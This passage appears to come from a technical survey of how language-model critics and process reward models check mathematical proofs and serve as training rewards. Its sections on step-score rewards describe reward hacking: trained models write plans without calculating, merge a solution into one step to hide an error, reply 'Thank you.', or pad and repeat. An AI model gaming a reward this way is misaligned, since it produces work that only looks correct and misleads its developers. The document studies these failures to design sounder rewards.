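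| 91 problems at the level of China's school league | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects | Its own verifier |
| IMO Shortlist 2024, 31 problems | Scores rise with each round of revision | Its own verifier |

The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is weak evidence, because only DeepSeek's generator was trained on this verifier's scores. The contest results are much stronger evidence. The proofs for the problems the system fully solved passed all 64 checks, and on most of the other problems the generator correctly identified the gaps in its own proofs. But the three contests contain only 24 problems, too few to estimate how often a flawed proof would pass all 64 checks.

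### Critics on solutions by strong models

Many of the solutions in *ProcessBench* came from small models, whose mistakes are often easy to see. For *Hard2Verify* (October 2025), Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve 80 competition problems from 2024 or later, and kept 200 solutions. The markers judged 780 of the 1,860 steps (42%) wrong, partly because a step that relies on an earlier error also counts as wrong.

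The researchers tested 29 critics and PRMs. The table gives the harmonic mean of each verifier's accuracies on correct and flawed work, the same kind of score as in *ProcessBench*.

| Verifier | Finding the first error | Judging every step | Judging the whole solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.7 | 85.8 | 89.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 60.6 | 74.6 | 83.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 83.1 | 85.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.3 | 60.4 | 73.4 |
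| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 37.3 | 35.5 | 64.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.5 | 18.4 | 28.2 |

Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter PRM scored 78.3 at finding the first error on *ProcessBench*, but 37.3 on the same task here. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5. The weak critics all mark nearly every step correct, so they pass almost all the sound steps and catch almost none of the errors.

The way of asking matters too. When GPT-5 labelled every step and the researchers read off the first one it had marked wrong, its score for finding the first error rose from 69.7 to 75.7. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about 10 points. But the same change cost Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, almost 12, so it isn't a general remedy. (*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) goes further and rewrites the proof into modules before the critic sees it.)

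Wang, Singh and colleagues later tested newer models on judging every step, so their scores should be compared with GPT-5's 85.8, not its 69.7. With the benchmark's original prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 85.3, no better than GPT-5. With their own prompt, which asks for a list of specific defects, it scored 83.9, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 (73.7), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (71.2), Gemini 3.1 Pro (69.5) and the open model GLM-5.2 (69.4). Gemini 3.1's score does not show a decline from Gemini 2.5, because the prompts differ. A model asked to list defects may flag only the step where an error arises, while the benchmark also labels the steps that inherit it as wrong. Opus 4.6 fits this pattern, since about 82% of the steps it flagged were wrong but it flagged only 62.5% of the wrong steps.

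University mathematics is harder still. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts mark 888 proofs written by language models, on material from undergraduate courses to doctoral qualifying exams, and also compared each critic's reasons with the experts'.

| Critic | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
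| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

In about a quarter of the cases where GPT-5.5 correctly rejected a proof, its reasons didn't match the experts' account of what was wrong. DeepSeek's first reward had not penalised this behaviour. A language model made the comparisons, but it agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time. The rates would probably be higher on ordinary proofs, since Kong and colleagues chose proofs on which a smaller critic's verdicts varied from one reading to the next.

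### What repeated checking can and can't catch

Suppose a proof contains an error that each pass has only a 5% chance of catching. If the passes are independent, the chance that all 64 miss it is

$$0.95^{64} \approx 0.038$$

or about 4%. So a critic that nearly always misses an error in one reading can be very likely to catch it in 64.

By the same arithmetic, if each pass wrongly objects to a valid proof 5% of the time, only 4% of valid proofs get through all 64. Requiring every pass to agree is therefore useful only if the critic rarely invents faults, which gives the meta-verifier a second purpose.

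The passes aren't independent, because the same model makes all of them and tends to miss the same errors each time. If one flawed proof in ten contains an error that the model can never detect, the share of flawed proofs that survives 64 passes rises from 4% to about 13%, and more passes cannot bring it below 10%.

Kong and colleagues' results show that the passes can be far from independent. In a test on 94 proofs, their trained verifier accepted 23.0% of the invalid proofs and 81.4% of the valid ones in a single pass. They then accepted a proof only if eight passes all accepted it. If the passes had been independent, fewer than one in 100,000 invalid proofs and only 19% of valid ones would have been accepted. The actual figures were 15.0% and 79.4%. Some errors are much harder to see than others, and the verifier tends to miss the same ones every time.

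Changing the model doesn't always help. The three judges that Taşaltı and colleagues tested nearly always missed an altered number in the middle of a solution, however large the change. Verifiers that work in different ways may share fewer errors. *Theoria* (2026) compares a system that checks each rewriting of an argument with two judges that read the solution as a whole. In each pair of these three verifiers, both got wrong only 14% to 36% of the problems that at least one got wrong. All three failed on just 2 of the 15 problems that at least one got wrong, although 15 is a small number to generalise from.

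The way verdicts are combined matters at least as much as their number. Suppose a critic catches a certain error 30% of the time and makes nine independent passes. At least one pass catches the error 96% of the time, but a majority does so only 10% of the time. Voting makes a critic more consistent, so it helps with errors the critic usually catches but hurts with those it usually misses. This would explain why voting helped *GenPRM* on the easier *ProcessBench* but did almost nothing for gpt-oss-20B on *Hard2Verify*, where Pandit and colleagues sampled up to 16 quick readings. Letting that model reason for longer in a single reading raised its score from 59.7 to 70.9.

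Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, reject a proof as soon as any pass finds a fault. On olympiad proofs, adding passes kept improving this method's results but barely changed those of majority voting. Their most efficient version checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops at the first fault. With at most seven checks per proof, it raised the balanced score of the small model GPT-5-mini on 1,000 proofs from 76.8 to 83.3, but lowered the share of valid proofs the model accepted from 91.7% to 85.0%.

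Wang, Singh and colleagues got similar results from panels of critics. Majority voting on each step did badly, because critics seldom object to exactly the same step. Pooling all their objections gave most of the benefit, and a moderated discussion between the critics did better than pooling for four of six panels. The open model gpt-oss-120b scored at most 69.3 alone on *Hard2Verify*, but three copies of it reached 82.3 after such a discussion. This cost $12.35 for all 200 solutions, while a single reading by Claude Opus 4.6 cost $79.13 and scored 73.7.

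### When few proofs are valid

A critic's accuracy doesn't say how far to trust a proof it has accepted. That also depends on how many of the proofs were valid to begin with. Suppose 5% of a model's proofs for a hard problem are valid, and the critic is right 90% of the time on valid and invalid proofs alike. Out of 1,000 proofs:

| | Proofs | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 50 | 45 |
| Invalid | 950 | 95 |
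| Total | 1,000 | 140 |

Only 45 of the 140 accepted proofs, about 32%, are valid. If half of all the proofs checked had been valid, 90% of the accepted ones would be. A 5% share of valid proofs is plausible for hard problems. In *Hard2Verify*, the markers found only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions entirely correct.

A second, independent check with the same accuracy would leave about 40 valid and 10 invalid proofs, so roughly 81% of the accepted proofs would be valid. But if the second check misses the same errors as the first, all 95 invalid proofs pass again and the figure stays near 32%. With the rates that Kong and colleagues measured for GPT-5.5 (78.9% and 73.3%), only about 13% of the proofs accepted by a single check would be valid.

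When the solver can rarely solve a problem, generating more attempts makes it more likely that the critic will accept an invalid proof, because it could miss the error in each new one. The search keeps the proofs that the critic accepts, and if the solver cannot solve the problem at all, all of those are wrong.

### Strict and lenient critics

Claude Opus 4.8 accepts nearly every valid proof and most invalid ones. GPT-5.5 catches far more errors but rejects one valid proof in five. *Strictness* is a critic's overall tendency to reject proofs, and a developer can change it without making the critic better at mathematics.

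The wording of a prompt can make a model reject too many proofs. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested six models with three prompts on human-graded olympiad proofs. With a prompt that required a strict step-by-step evaluation, the models caught almost every flawed proof, but only because they rejected so many proofs, valid or not. This prompt lowered the average of GPT-5.2's accuracy on valid proofs and its accuracy on flawed proofs by 27.3%.

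Lenient critics in their study tend to make two kinds of mistake. Some restate the flawed reasoning and approve it. Others notice a gap, fill it themselves, and pass the proof as if its author had supplied the missing argument. One prompt makes use of this second habit by telling the critic to repair the proof, and to fail it if the repair took any real work. The strictest prompt caught only 108 of 140 errors, while twelve prompts together caught all but 3. The final system makes twelve calls with eight different prompts and accepts a proof if at least eight calls do. With this system, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 improved from 75.5% to 85.2% on one collection, on a par with frontier models.

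Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, found signs that a critic may settle on its verdict before writing its reasons. In one word problem, the solution simplifies (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59. An 8-billion-parameter critic accepted this step without redoing the arithmetic. In another problem, it rejected a correct calculation of a rectangle's area, objecting to how the diagram was labelled.

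The researchers then examined the network's internal values at the paragraph break just before the critic discusses a step. They averaged these values separately for cases where the critic caught an error and cases where it missed one, then subtracted the second average from the first. Adding this difference to the network's state as it ran reduced missed errors by a third on school-level competition problems. A similar adjustment towards leniency reduced wrong rejections by 56.5%. The stricter critic correctly calculated the sum about the bandages in the word problem as x + 59, so it already had the ability. Each adjustment on its own made the opposite mistake more common, so the final method first estimates whether the solution is right and then chooses the direction. On *Hard2Verify*, this raised a specially trained 20-billion-parameter critic's score for finding the first error from 41.5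 to 51.1.

Whether a model is too strict sometimes depends on the standard a proof is meant to meet. Kong and colleagues examined the 95 valid proofs that GPT-5.5 had rejected and attributed 94 of the rejections to harsh treatment of conventional omissions, equivalent formulations or notation. An examiner would call these rejections mistakes, but a developer who wants fully explicit proofs might not.

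In other cases the benchmark is wrong. Huang, Tang and colleagues reviewed proofs that critics had rejected although the human markers had passed them.

| Critic | Real, critical error | Minor fault | No real fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

The three stronger critics mostly found real faults that the markers had missed or forgiven. The researchers judged this themselves, and they had an interest in showing that their method rejects few valid proofs. But the small Qwen model was wrong in 18 cases out of 20, and the researchers' interest cannot explain so large a difference. The best critics' published scores on this benchmark are probably too low.

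### Checking one's own work

A model that criticises its own solution might miss an error for the same reason it made the error. Pandit and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in those of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. But GPT-5 also caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors may just be hard for any model to detect. If so, the only sign that Gemini favours its own work is that it accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's.

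Training can improve self-checking. After training with the reward for honest self-assessment, DeepSeek's generator made 32 separate attempts at each IMO Shortlist problem, revised each one and picked the proof it had scored highest. The verifier used to train the generator scored these picks well above the average attempt. The result therefore shows that the generator had learned to predict the verifier's scores, but it is only indirect evidence that the generator could recognise a sound proof.

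### Is judging easier than solving?

Pandit and colleagues offer some evidence for the intuition that checking a proof is easier than finding one. They had each of their three solvers judge its own solutions and compared, for each problem, the share of steps the solver got right with the share it judged correctly. The second share was higher on nearly every problem. But a critic that accepted every step without checking would have equal shares, since it would judge correctly exactly the steps that were right. A higher second share therefore only means that the solver rejected more wrong steps than right ones.

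Naik and colleagues have better evidence. The weakest of their six models averaged 76.6% when judging olympiad proofs and the strongest averaged 87.7%, a small gap for models that differ so much in size. The smaller models' main weakness was inconsistency, and well-chosen prompts removed much of it.

Kong and colleagues had eleven models solve 31 problems at the level of doctoral exams and judge other proofs for the same problems. They compared the models' rankings on these skills using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. Solving had a correlation of 0.78 with rejecting invalid proofs but −0.49 with accepting valid ones, because some of the weakest solvers accepted nearly everything. These two effects largely cancel in the overall judging score, which had a correlation of 0.21 with solving. GLM-5.2, the best judge overall, proved only 36%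 of the results, against 62% for GPT-5.5.

A critic doesn't have to be the best solver, but catching a subtle error seems to take much of the same skill as solving. That skill isn't always enough. Incomplete arguments and similar structural faults caused only 2 of GPT-5.5's 94 failed proof attempts, but they accounted for 25 of the 112 invalid proofs it accepted from other models.

New mathematics is harder to check because the critic may know little about the field. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports on 21 research-grade proofs that experts had already classified as valid or invalid, and warns that language models easily accept a false proof in an unfamiliar field if it is written in suitably formal language. Its system accepts a step only after working out the details. Because of this strictness, the system failed to confirm three of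 the valid proofs.

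## Using step verdicts as a training reward

Shao and colleagues trained DeepSeekMath-V2's proof generator using a critic's scores as the reward. For problems with a checkable answer, however, most developers still reward only the answer. Step scorers are good at picking the best of several finished solutions, but training requires a better verifier than this selection does.

Best-of-N selection doesn't change the solver, so a flaw in the verifier matters only if one of the sampled solutions triggers it. Suppose a PRM gives top marks to some kind of empty text that the solver writes once in 10,000 attempts. A set of eight solutions will include such a text about 0.08% of the time. But a training run that samples 512 solutions per update will encounter one about once every 20 updates, and each time the algorithm will make such text more likely, so the solver may eventually write little else.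 Ye and colleagues add that developers usually train the PRM beforehand on a fixed collection of solutions, and the solver's writing becomes less like that collection as training continues.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME problems with PRM scores as the only reward. The reward rose above 0.9 out of 1, while accuracy stayed below 4%. Low accuracy is expected from a model that small, but the PRM gave nearly full marks to solutions that were almost all wrong. The researchers attribute about 43% of the rise in reward to style. What the model learned to write also depended on the PRM. One that predicts the chance of success led it to write elaborate but flawed arguments. Another, used with the lowest step score as the reward, led it to write almost nothing, leaving little that could be marked wrong.

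### How models game step scores

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of such gaming. They trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to reward three small Qwen models. The PRM scored 57.5 on *ProcessBench*, a good result for its size at the time.

One model learned to write plans instead of solving problems. Asked for the value of 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, it wrote seven steps proposing operations such as combining the constant terms and converting cotangents to tangents, but it calculated nothing and never reached the answer, 12. A plan that states no result contains nothing false, so none of its steps risks being marked wrong. The same would be true of steps that only restated the problem.

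Another model put its whole solution into a single step. The PRM treated a blank line as the end of a step, and one version of the training algorithm penalised solutions with many steps, so the model stopped writing blank lines. In one example, the task was to find the length of the median from Q in a triangle with PQ = QR = 34 and PR = 32. The model placed Q at (0, 0), P at (0, 34) and R at (32, 0), which makes QR 32 instead of 34, and arrived at √545, about 23.3, instead of the correct length of 30. Because the whole solution was one step, the PRM could no longer locate the error.

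Models trained on step scores alone most often learned to stop at once. They replied "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or sent nothing. This kind of PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it can't detect that nothing follows, and a polite remark contains no mistake. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports the same kinds of gaming with newer scorers. Changing the pattern of labels used to train a scorer eliminated the empty replies, but the model then wrote one long step instead.

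Padding is more likely when the reward depends on the average step score. When Ye and colleagues added that average to the outcome reward, the model's solutions kept getting longer, with wordy, repetitive steps. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) had already reported unnecessary steps and nonsensical text under PRM rewards.

Checking the answer as well doesn't always prevent this. In one of Cheng and colleagues' runs, which combined answer checks with doubled step rewards, the model began writing long, highly repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. The answer checker didn't penalize repetition, and the PRM's training data contained no examples of it. Training collapsed within five updates. When the researchers stopped rewarding solutions with word-for-word repetition, the model repeated itself using near-synonyms instead.

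### Adding, averaging or taking the minimum

Some of this gaming follows from the arithmetic of the reward. Suppose a PRM gives 0.9 to an ordinary safe step, 0.1 to an invalid one and 0.95 to "Thank you".

| Solution | Sum | Mean | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, 5 steps | 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Flawed, 4 safe steps and 1 invalid one | 3.7 | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| The same flawed solution with 15 more safe steps | 17.2 | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
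| "Thank you" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Summing the step scores ranks the padded solution far above the valid one. Averaging them ranks it below, but padding still raises the flawed solution's score from 0.74 to 0.86. Extra steps can never raise the product or the minimum, so these two rules prevent padding. For the same reason, they favour the shortest responses, ranking "Thank you" first, and so increase the incentive to stop early.

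Another approach rewards the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps. When these differences are added up over a solution, all but the first and last scores cancel, so a model can't raise the total indefinitely by adding steps. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* uses a method of this kind, called Delta, and another that clips high scores.

Standard reinforcement learning uses sums. It credits step $t$ of a solution with its own score and the scores of all the steps after it, whereas Cheng and colleagues use the lowest of those scores:

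$$G_t^{\text{sum}} = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_n, \qquad G_t^{\text{min}} = \min(r_t, \dots, r_n)$$

Under their rule, steps after the worst one get no credit or blame. They illustrate the effect with a nine-step solution from training, which has three planning steps followed by six working steps. Their PRM gives wrong steps negative scores. When scores are summed, the planning steps receive credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six working steps receive negative credits. Training would therefore encourage the planning and discourage the attempt to solve the problem. When a softened minimum is used instead, every credit is negative, and the lowest, −0.32, falls on the first wrong step.

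Training on the sum of step scores collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the models averaged about 30 on five benchmarks, down from 39.5 before training. Training on the minimum step score was stable for more than 200 updates, but when step scores were the only reward, the model began exploiting flaws in the reward at about update 270. Adding answer checks for 800 of the 8,000 training problems prevented this exploitation.

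The best version of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model averaged 48.3 across five benchmarks when trained with answer checks alone, 49.3 with step scores alone and 53.3 with both. Nearly all of the gain from combining them comes from AMC 2023, a set of only 40 problems, on which the combined version scored 82.5 and the other two 60.0. On the other four benchmarks, the three versions averaged 45.3 with answer checks, 45.4 with step scores and 46.0 with both. The gain in speed is more convincing because models trained with step scores reached the same accuracy on one benchmark in about 30% of the updates needed with answer checks alone.

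Cheng and colleagues call summing step rewards the main cause of gaming. Their training records, *Logs of PURE*, suggest that the supply of reference answers matters at least as much. When all 8,000 problems had reference answers, training with sums was also stable, and the model's average score was 51.2.

### Why DeepSeek set step scorers aside

In early 2025, DeepSeek-AI listed PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts. The company gave three reasons, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and their correctness is hard to judge. A learned step scorer also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it complicates the whole training process. *DeepSeek-R1* describes PRMs as good at ranking a model's best responses and helpful in guided search, but in large-scale reinforcement learning, their benefits didn't justify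 the extra computation.

This was a judgement about the PRMs of the time and reasoning in general, but mathematical solutions are easier to divide into steps than most other text. The objection about gaming has held up well, since every run in which Cheng and colleagues used step scores alone ended in gaming. DeepSeek later accepted the extra work of retraining when it improved DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier along with the generator.

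Most later designs keep the answer check and give the step verdicts a smaller role. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026), for example, gives extra reward to the correct opening part of a solution, so that a late mistake doesn't count against everything before it.

### Choosing which solutions to learn from

Ye and colleagues' method, PROF, samples more solutions than it needs and uses the PRM's step scores to decide which to keep, rather than adding those scores to the reward. Suppose it samples 16 solutions to a problem and keeps eight, and ten of the 16 have the right answer. It keeps the four right solutions with the highest average step scores and the four wrong ones with the lowest. GRPO then trains on these eight with the usual outcome reward. If only two of the 16 were wrong, PROF would keep both, along with six right ones, to stay as close as possible to an even split. A penalty lowers the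 ranking of solutions with a single step or too many steps.

A model trained this way still benefits from writing correct solutions that the PRM scores highly, so the incentive to game the PRM is weaker but not gone. In the runs Ye and colleagues report, solution length grew in a controlled way, unlike in the runs that added step scores to the reward.

The filter is fairly weak. Among solutions with right answers from the untrained 7-billion-parameter model, discarding the half with the lowest step scores removed 65.88% of the flawed ones, whereas discarding half at random would have removed about 50%. The filter lowers the share of flawed solutions from 26% to about 18% of those kept.

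Filtering the wrong solutions by step score doesn't always help either. On a Llama model, whose writing differs from that of the Qwen models, it gave slightly lower accuracy than plain GRPO (22.7% against 23.6%). Choosing the wrong solutions at random instead gave 25.4%, while adding step scores to the reward gave only 15.7%.

### Keeping the answer in charge

Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, do put step scores into the reward, but they first remove the advantage that fluent wrong solutions would get from them. If $S_i$ is the overall step score of solution $i$ and $\bar S_{\text{wrong}}$ is the average for the wrong solutions in its group, their method, PROGRS, uses the advantage

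$$A_i = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + \lambda \cdot \begin{cases} S_i & \text{if the answer is right} \\ S_i - \bar S_{\text{wrong}} & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the step scores.

One of their problems asks for the maximum of (wx + xy + yz)/(w² + x² + y² + z²) for positive numbers. A model assumed all four numbers are equal and answered 3/4, but the maximum is (1 + √5)/4, about 0.81. Its solution is tidy and has a step score of 0.736. Subtracting 0.643, the average score of the wrong solutions in its group, reduces its bonus to 0.093. Correct solutions keep their full step score, because subtracting an average from their scores too brought their rewards closer to those of wrong solutions and worsened results in early tests.

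Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that the subtraction leaves the expected update unchanged and only reduces noise. That would be true if they subtracted the same amount from every solution in the group. But they subtract it only from the wrong solutions, which also makes wrong answers less likely, and this is probably why the method helps.

When every answer in a group is wrong, the outcome part of the advantage is zero, but the step scores still rank the solutions. The model can therefore learn from problems that give plain GRPO no signal. The drawback is that on these problems the PRM alone determines which wrong solution the model is trained to imitate.

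### Marking against a rubric

Mang and colleagues, who described "miracle steps", replaced the answer check with a mark for the whole solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a separate rubric for each training problem, based on the researchers' six types of flaw. A rubric may require the solver to check that a division is allowed, or to show how each result follows from the one before, so that a correct value given without a derivation loses marks. Each rubric has to accept any valid method. Gemini then marked sample solutions from 0 to 10, and the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to give the same marks.

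This marker was better than a PRM at finding flawed-correct solutions, with an F1 score of 0.69 against 0.38. But 17.6% of the solutions it gave 10 out of 10 were flawed.

Training a 4-billion-parameter solver on these marks reduced miracle steps in its solutions from 175 to 50 and neglected preconditions from 232 to 113. Unverified assumptions fell less, from 213 to 167. Errors that don't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to the solutions being more detailed.

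They also argue that the longer solutions aren't padding, because longer ones were less likely to pass verification (a correlation of −0.24). But the correlation doesn't measure whether the marker gives long solutions higher marks regardless of their validity, which would lead a model to pad. Another concern is that Gemini wrote the rubrics, produced the marks for training and judged the results, though a manual check found that it didn't favour the rubric-trained model's solutions.

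### Feedback in words

*STRIDE* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trains a solver and a critic together without step labels, and uses the critic's comments rather than its scores. The critic gets a reward for correctly predicting whether the final answer is right. When it correctly rejects a solution, it identifies the first faulty step. The solver then tries again from that step using the critic's comment, and also from each earlier step in case the error began sooner. GRPO compares the new attempts only by their final answers.

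If the critic's objection is nonsense and every new attempt fails, all the advantages are zero, so the objection does no harm. A bad comment can't directly raise the solver's reward, so the solver has no step score to game.

The researchers tested the parts of the method separately and together. On MATH-500, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 74.6 with plain GRPO. Restarting from several points without comments raised this to 79.1, and restarting only from the faulty step with comments raised it to 78.5. Doing both gave 84.6, but adding numerical step rewards lowered the score to 82.6. On problems the solver had failed at every attempt, 6.8% of guided attempts succeeded.

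However, if a comment nudges the solver into a lucky guess, the guess still earns as much as a valid derivation.

### Scoring a mistake together with its repair

Ordinary step labels penalise a solver for a mistake that it corrects in the next line. *Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) adds training examples that join two neighbouring steps. A wrong step followed by a right one is labelled positive, and the reverse is labelled negative. Two neutral steps in a row are also labelled negative, to discourage reasoning that makes no progress. After training, the reward model still scores one step at a time.

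In the test, the scorer chose each next step from a set of candidates, with a 72-billion-parameter solver. Both scorers were trained on the human labels in PRM800K.

| Candidates per step | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 70.0% | 64.4% | 61.1% | 58.8% | 57.7% |
| Hierarchical model | 72.2% | 71.1% | 74.4% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

The ordinary PRM did worse when it had more candidates to choose from, since a larger pool also includes more steps that the PRM wrongly scores highly. This is a mild form of the problem in training. But every figure is close to a multiple of 1/90, which suggests that the test had only 90 problems. With automatically labelled data, the ordinary PRM improved with more candidates, and the gap was much smaller. On MATH-500 with 512 candidates, it scored 68.8% against 73.6%.

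Wang, Jiang and colleagues present the model as a remedy for reward hacking, but they did no reinforcement learning because they lacked the computing power. Using it as a reward might create a new problem, because the model being trained could earn credit by making an easy mistake and then correcting it.

### Better answers or better steps

All these methods increase the share of correct answers for at least some models, but much less is known about whether they make the steps more valid.

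| Method | Model trained | Right answers, compared with outcome reward | Validity of the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum of step scores, plus some answer checks | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.3% to 53.3%, five benchmarks | Not measured |
| PROF | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% to 51.7%, five benchmarks | Flawed among right answers: 8% to 6% |
| PROGRS | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 69.7% to 74.9%, MATH-500 | Not measured |
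| Rubric marks | Qwen3-4B | 57.9% to 83.9%, AIME 2024, within 1,024 attempts | Also with approved reasoning: 26.7% to 62.6% |
| STRIDE | Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 74.6% to 84.6%, MATH-500 | Not measured |

The rows aren't comparable because the models, tests and baselines differ. Language models judged validity in both studies that measured it. The rubric result is the stronger of the two, although much of the gain in approved solutions comes from solving more problems. PROF's drop from 8% to 6% is small compared with the 26% that Ye and colleagues found in the untrained model. Training on answers alone seems to have removed most of the flaws, though the 26% and the 8% come from different problems.

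Ye and colleagues also cite higher Monte Carlo scores for the steps of PROF's solutions, but those are evidence of promise, not of validity.

*Reward Granularity in RLVR*, published in July 2026, directly compared reward mixtures and found that accuracy and validity can move in opposite directions. The experiments trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school word problems. A program, rather than a learned step scorer, compared each calculation with those in a worked solution. The process reward was the share of steps that matched, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference.

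| Share of the reward that came from steps | Right answers, 1,319 problems | Valid solutions, 45 problems |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% | 61.1% | 60% |
| 50% | 57.4% | not reported |
| 10% | 49.3% | not reported |
| 0% (answers only) | 53.8% | 40% |
| No training | 33.1% | 56% |

The model rewarded only for its steps gave the most correct answers but the fewest valid solutions. These results contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that rewarding only steps produced more valid steps than rewarding only answers.

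Each row comes from a single training run, so the ten-point lead in accuracy over outcome reward might shrink or grow if the run were repeated. The validity figures are less reliable because they come from only 45 problems. The gap between 22% (10 solutions) and 40% (18 solutions) could be due to chance. The 90% mixture's lead, with 27 valid solutions, is less likely to be due to chance. Larger models may behave differently.

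The low validity has a plausible explanation. The model trained only on steps wrote long solutions that differed in length from the reference by 6.5 steps on average, compared with 3.6 for the model trained on answers. GPT-4o often found contradictions in these long solutions. A program that checks each calculation separately can give credit for two contradictory steps, as long as each matches a line in the worked solution.

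## Translating steps into code, formal logic or smaller claims

Two calculations can each be correct and still contradict each other, so a checker has to examine what a step relies on as well as what it states. Systems that translate steps mostly follow the same procedure. A language model identifies the premises a step uses and the claim the step adds, then translates both into a language that a program can read. The program tries to determine whether the claim follows from the premises. It works only from the translation, so it can't detect translation errors.

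### One step in three tools

In the earlier example, "x² = 2x, so x = 2", the solver divides by x without checking that it isn't zero. The premise is x² = 2x, the claim is x = 2, and x is a real number.

A computer algebra system can solve the premise:

```python
from sympy import symbols, solve
x = symbols("x", real=True)
print(solve(x**2 - 2*x, x))
```

This prints `[0, 2]`. Since 0 satisfies the premise but not the claim, the claim doesn't follow. But the result depends on the query. A translator that treats the line as a division might use SymPy to simplify x²/x and 2x/x. SymPy returns x and 2 without adding the condition that x isn't zero, so the step passes.

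A logic solver such as Z3 searches for values that make a list of statements true. To test whether a claim follows, the translator lists the premises together with the *denial* of the claim:

```
(declare-const x Real)
(assert (= (* x x) (* 2 x)))
(assert (not (= x 2)))
(check-sat)
```

Z3 returns `sat` (satisfiable) and can supply the counterexample, x = 0. If an earlier line of the solution established that x isn't zero, the translator adds that as a premise. The result changes to `unsat`, which means no counterexample exists and the claim follows. Z3 can also return `unknown`, which means it could not decide. No solver can decide every polynomial equation in whole numbers.

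Lean is a programming language and proof assistant whose small core program, the kernel, checks every inference of a formal proof. Researchers call automatic translation into such a language *autoformalisation*. In Lean the step becomes

```lean
theorem step (x : ℝ) (h : x^2 = 2*x) (hx : x ≠ 0) :
    x = 2 := by sorry
```

Here `h` and `hx` are the premises, the claim comes after the last colon, and `sorry` is a placeholder for the proof. A prover, usually a language model trained on Lean, tries to write the missing proof, and the kernel checks each attempt. The proof only has to cancel x from both sides. Without `hx`, the statement is false and every attempt fails, but the failures don't prove that it is false. That requires proving that a counterexample exists.

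| Tool | The claim follows | The claim doesn't follow | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| SymPy | Every solution of the premises satisfies the claim | Some solution doesn't | SymPy can't solve the premises |
| Z3 | `unsat` | `sat`, with a counterexample | `unknown`, or time runs out |
| Lean | The kernel accepts a proof | The kernel accepts a proof that a counterexample exists | The kernel accepts neither |

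The choice of premises can also change whether a solver accepts a step. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three facts: A is true, A implies B, and B implies C. A solution correctly derives B from the first two facts, then derives C from B and "A implies B". C is true, but the second step cites the wrong rule, and a solver rejects it because B and "A implies B" can both hold when C is false. If the translator had supplied all three facts as premises, the step would have passed.

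### What an unproved step means

A prover can fail to prove a correct step because the step was translated wrongly. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) lists variable types, implicit constraints and the current state of the proof as things a translator into Lean has to get right. For example, a step that divides by x may depend on a condition, given ten lines earlier, that x isn't zero. If the translator leaves that condition out, the correct step becomes a false statement.

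The choice of number type can also let a wrong step pass. If the translator declares the numbers in 12/36 = 1/3 as natural numbers, Lean rounds both quotients down to 0 and the statement is true. But 12/36 = 1/4 is then true as well.

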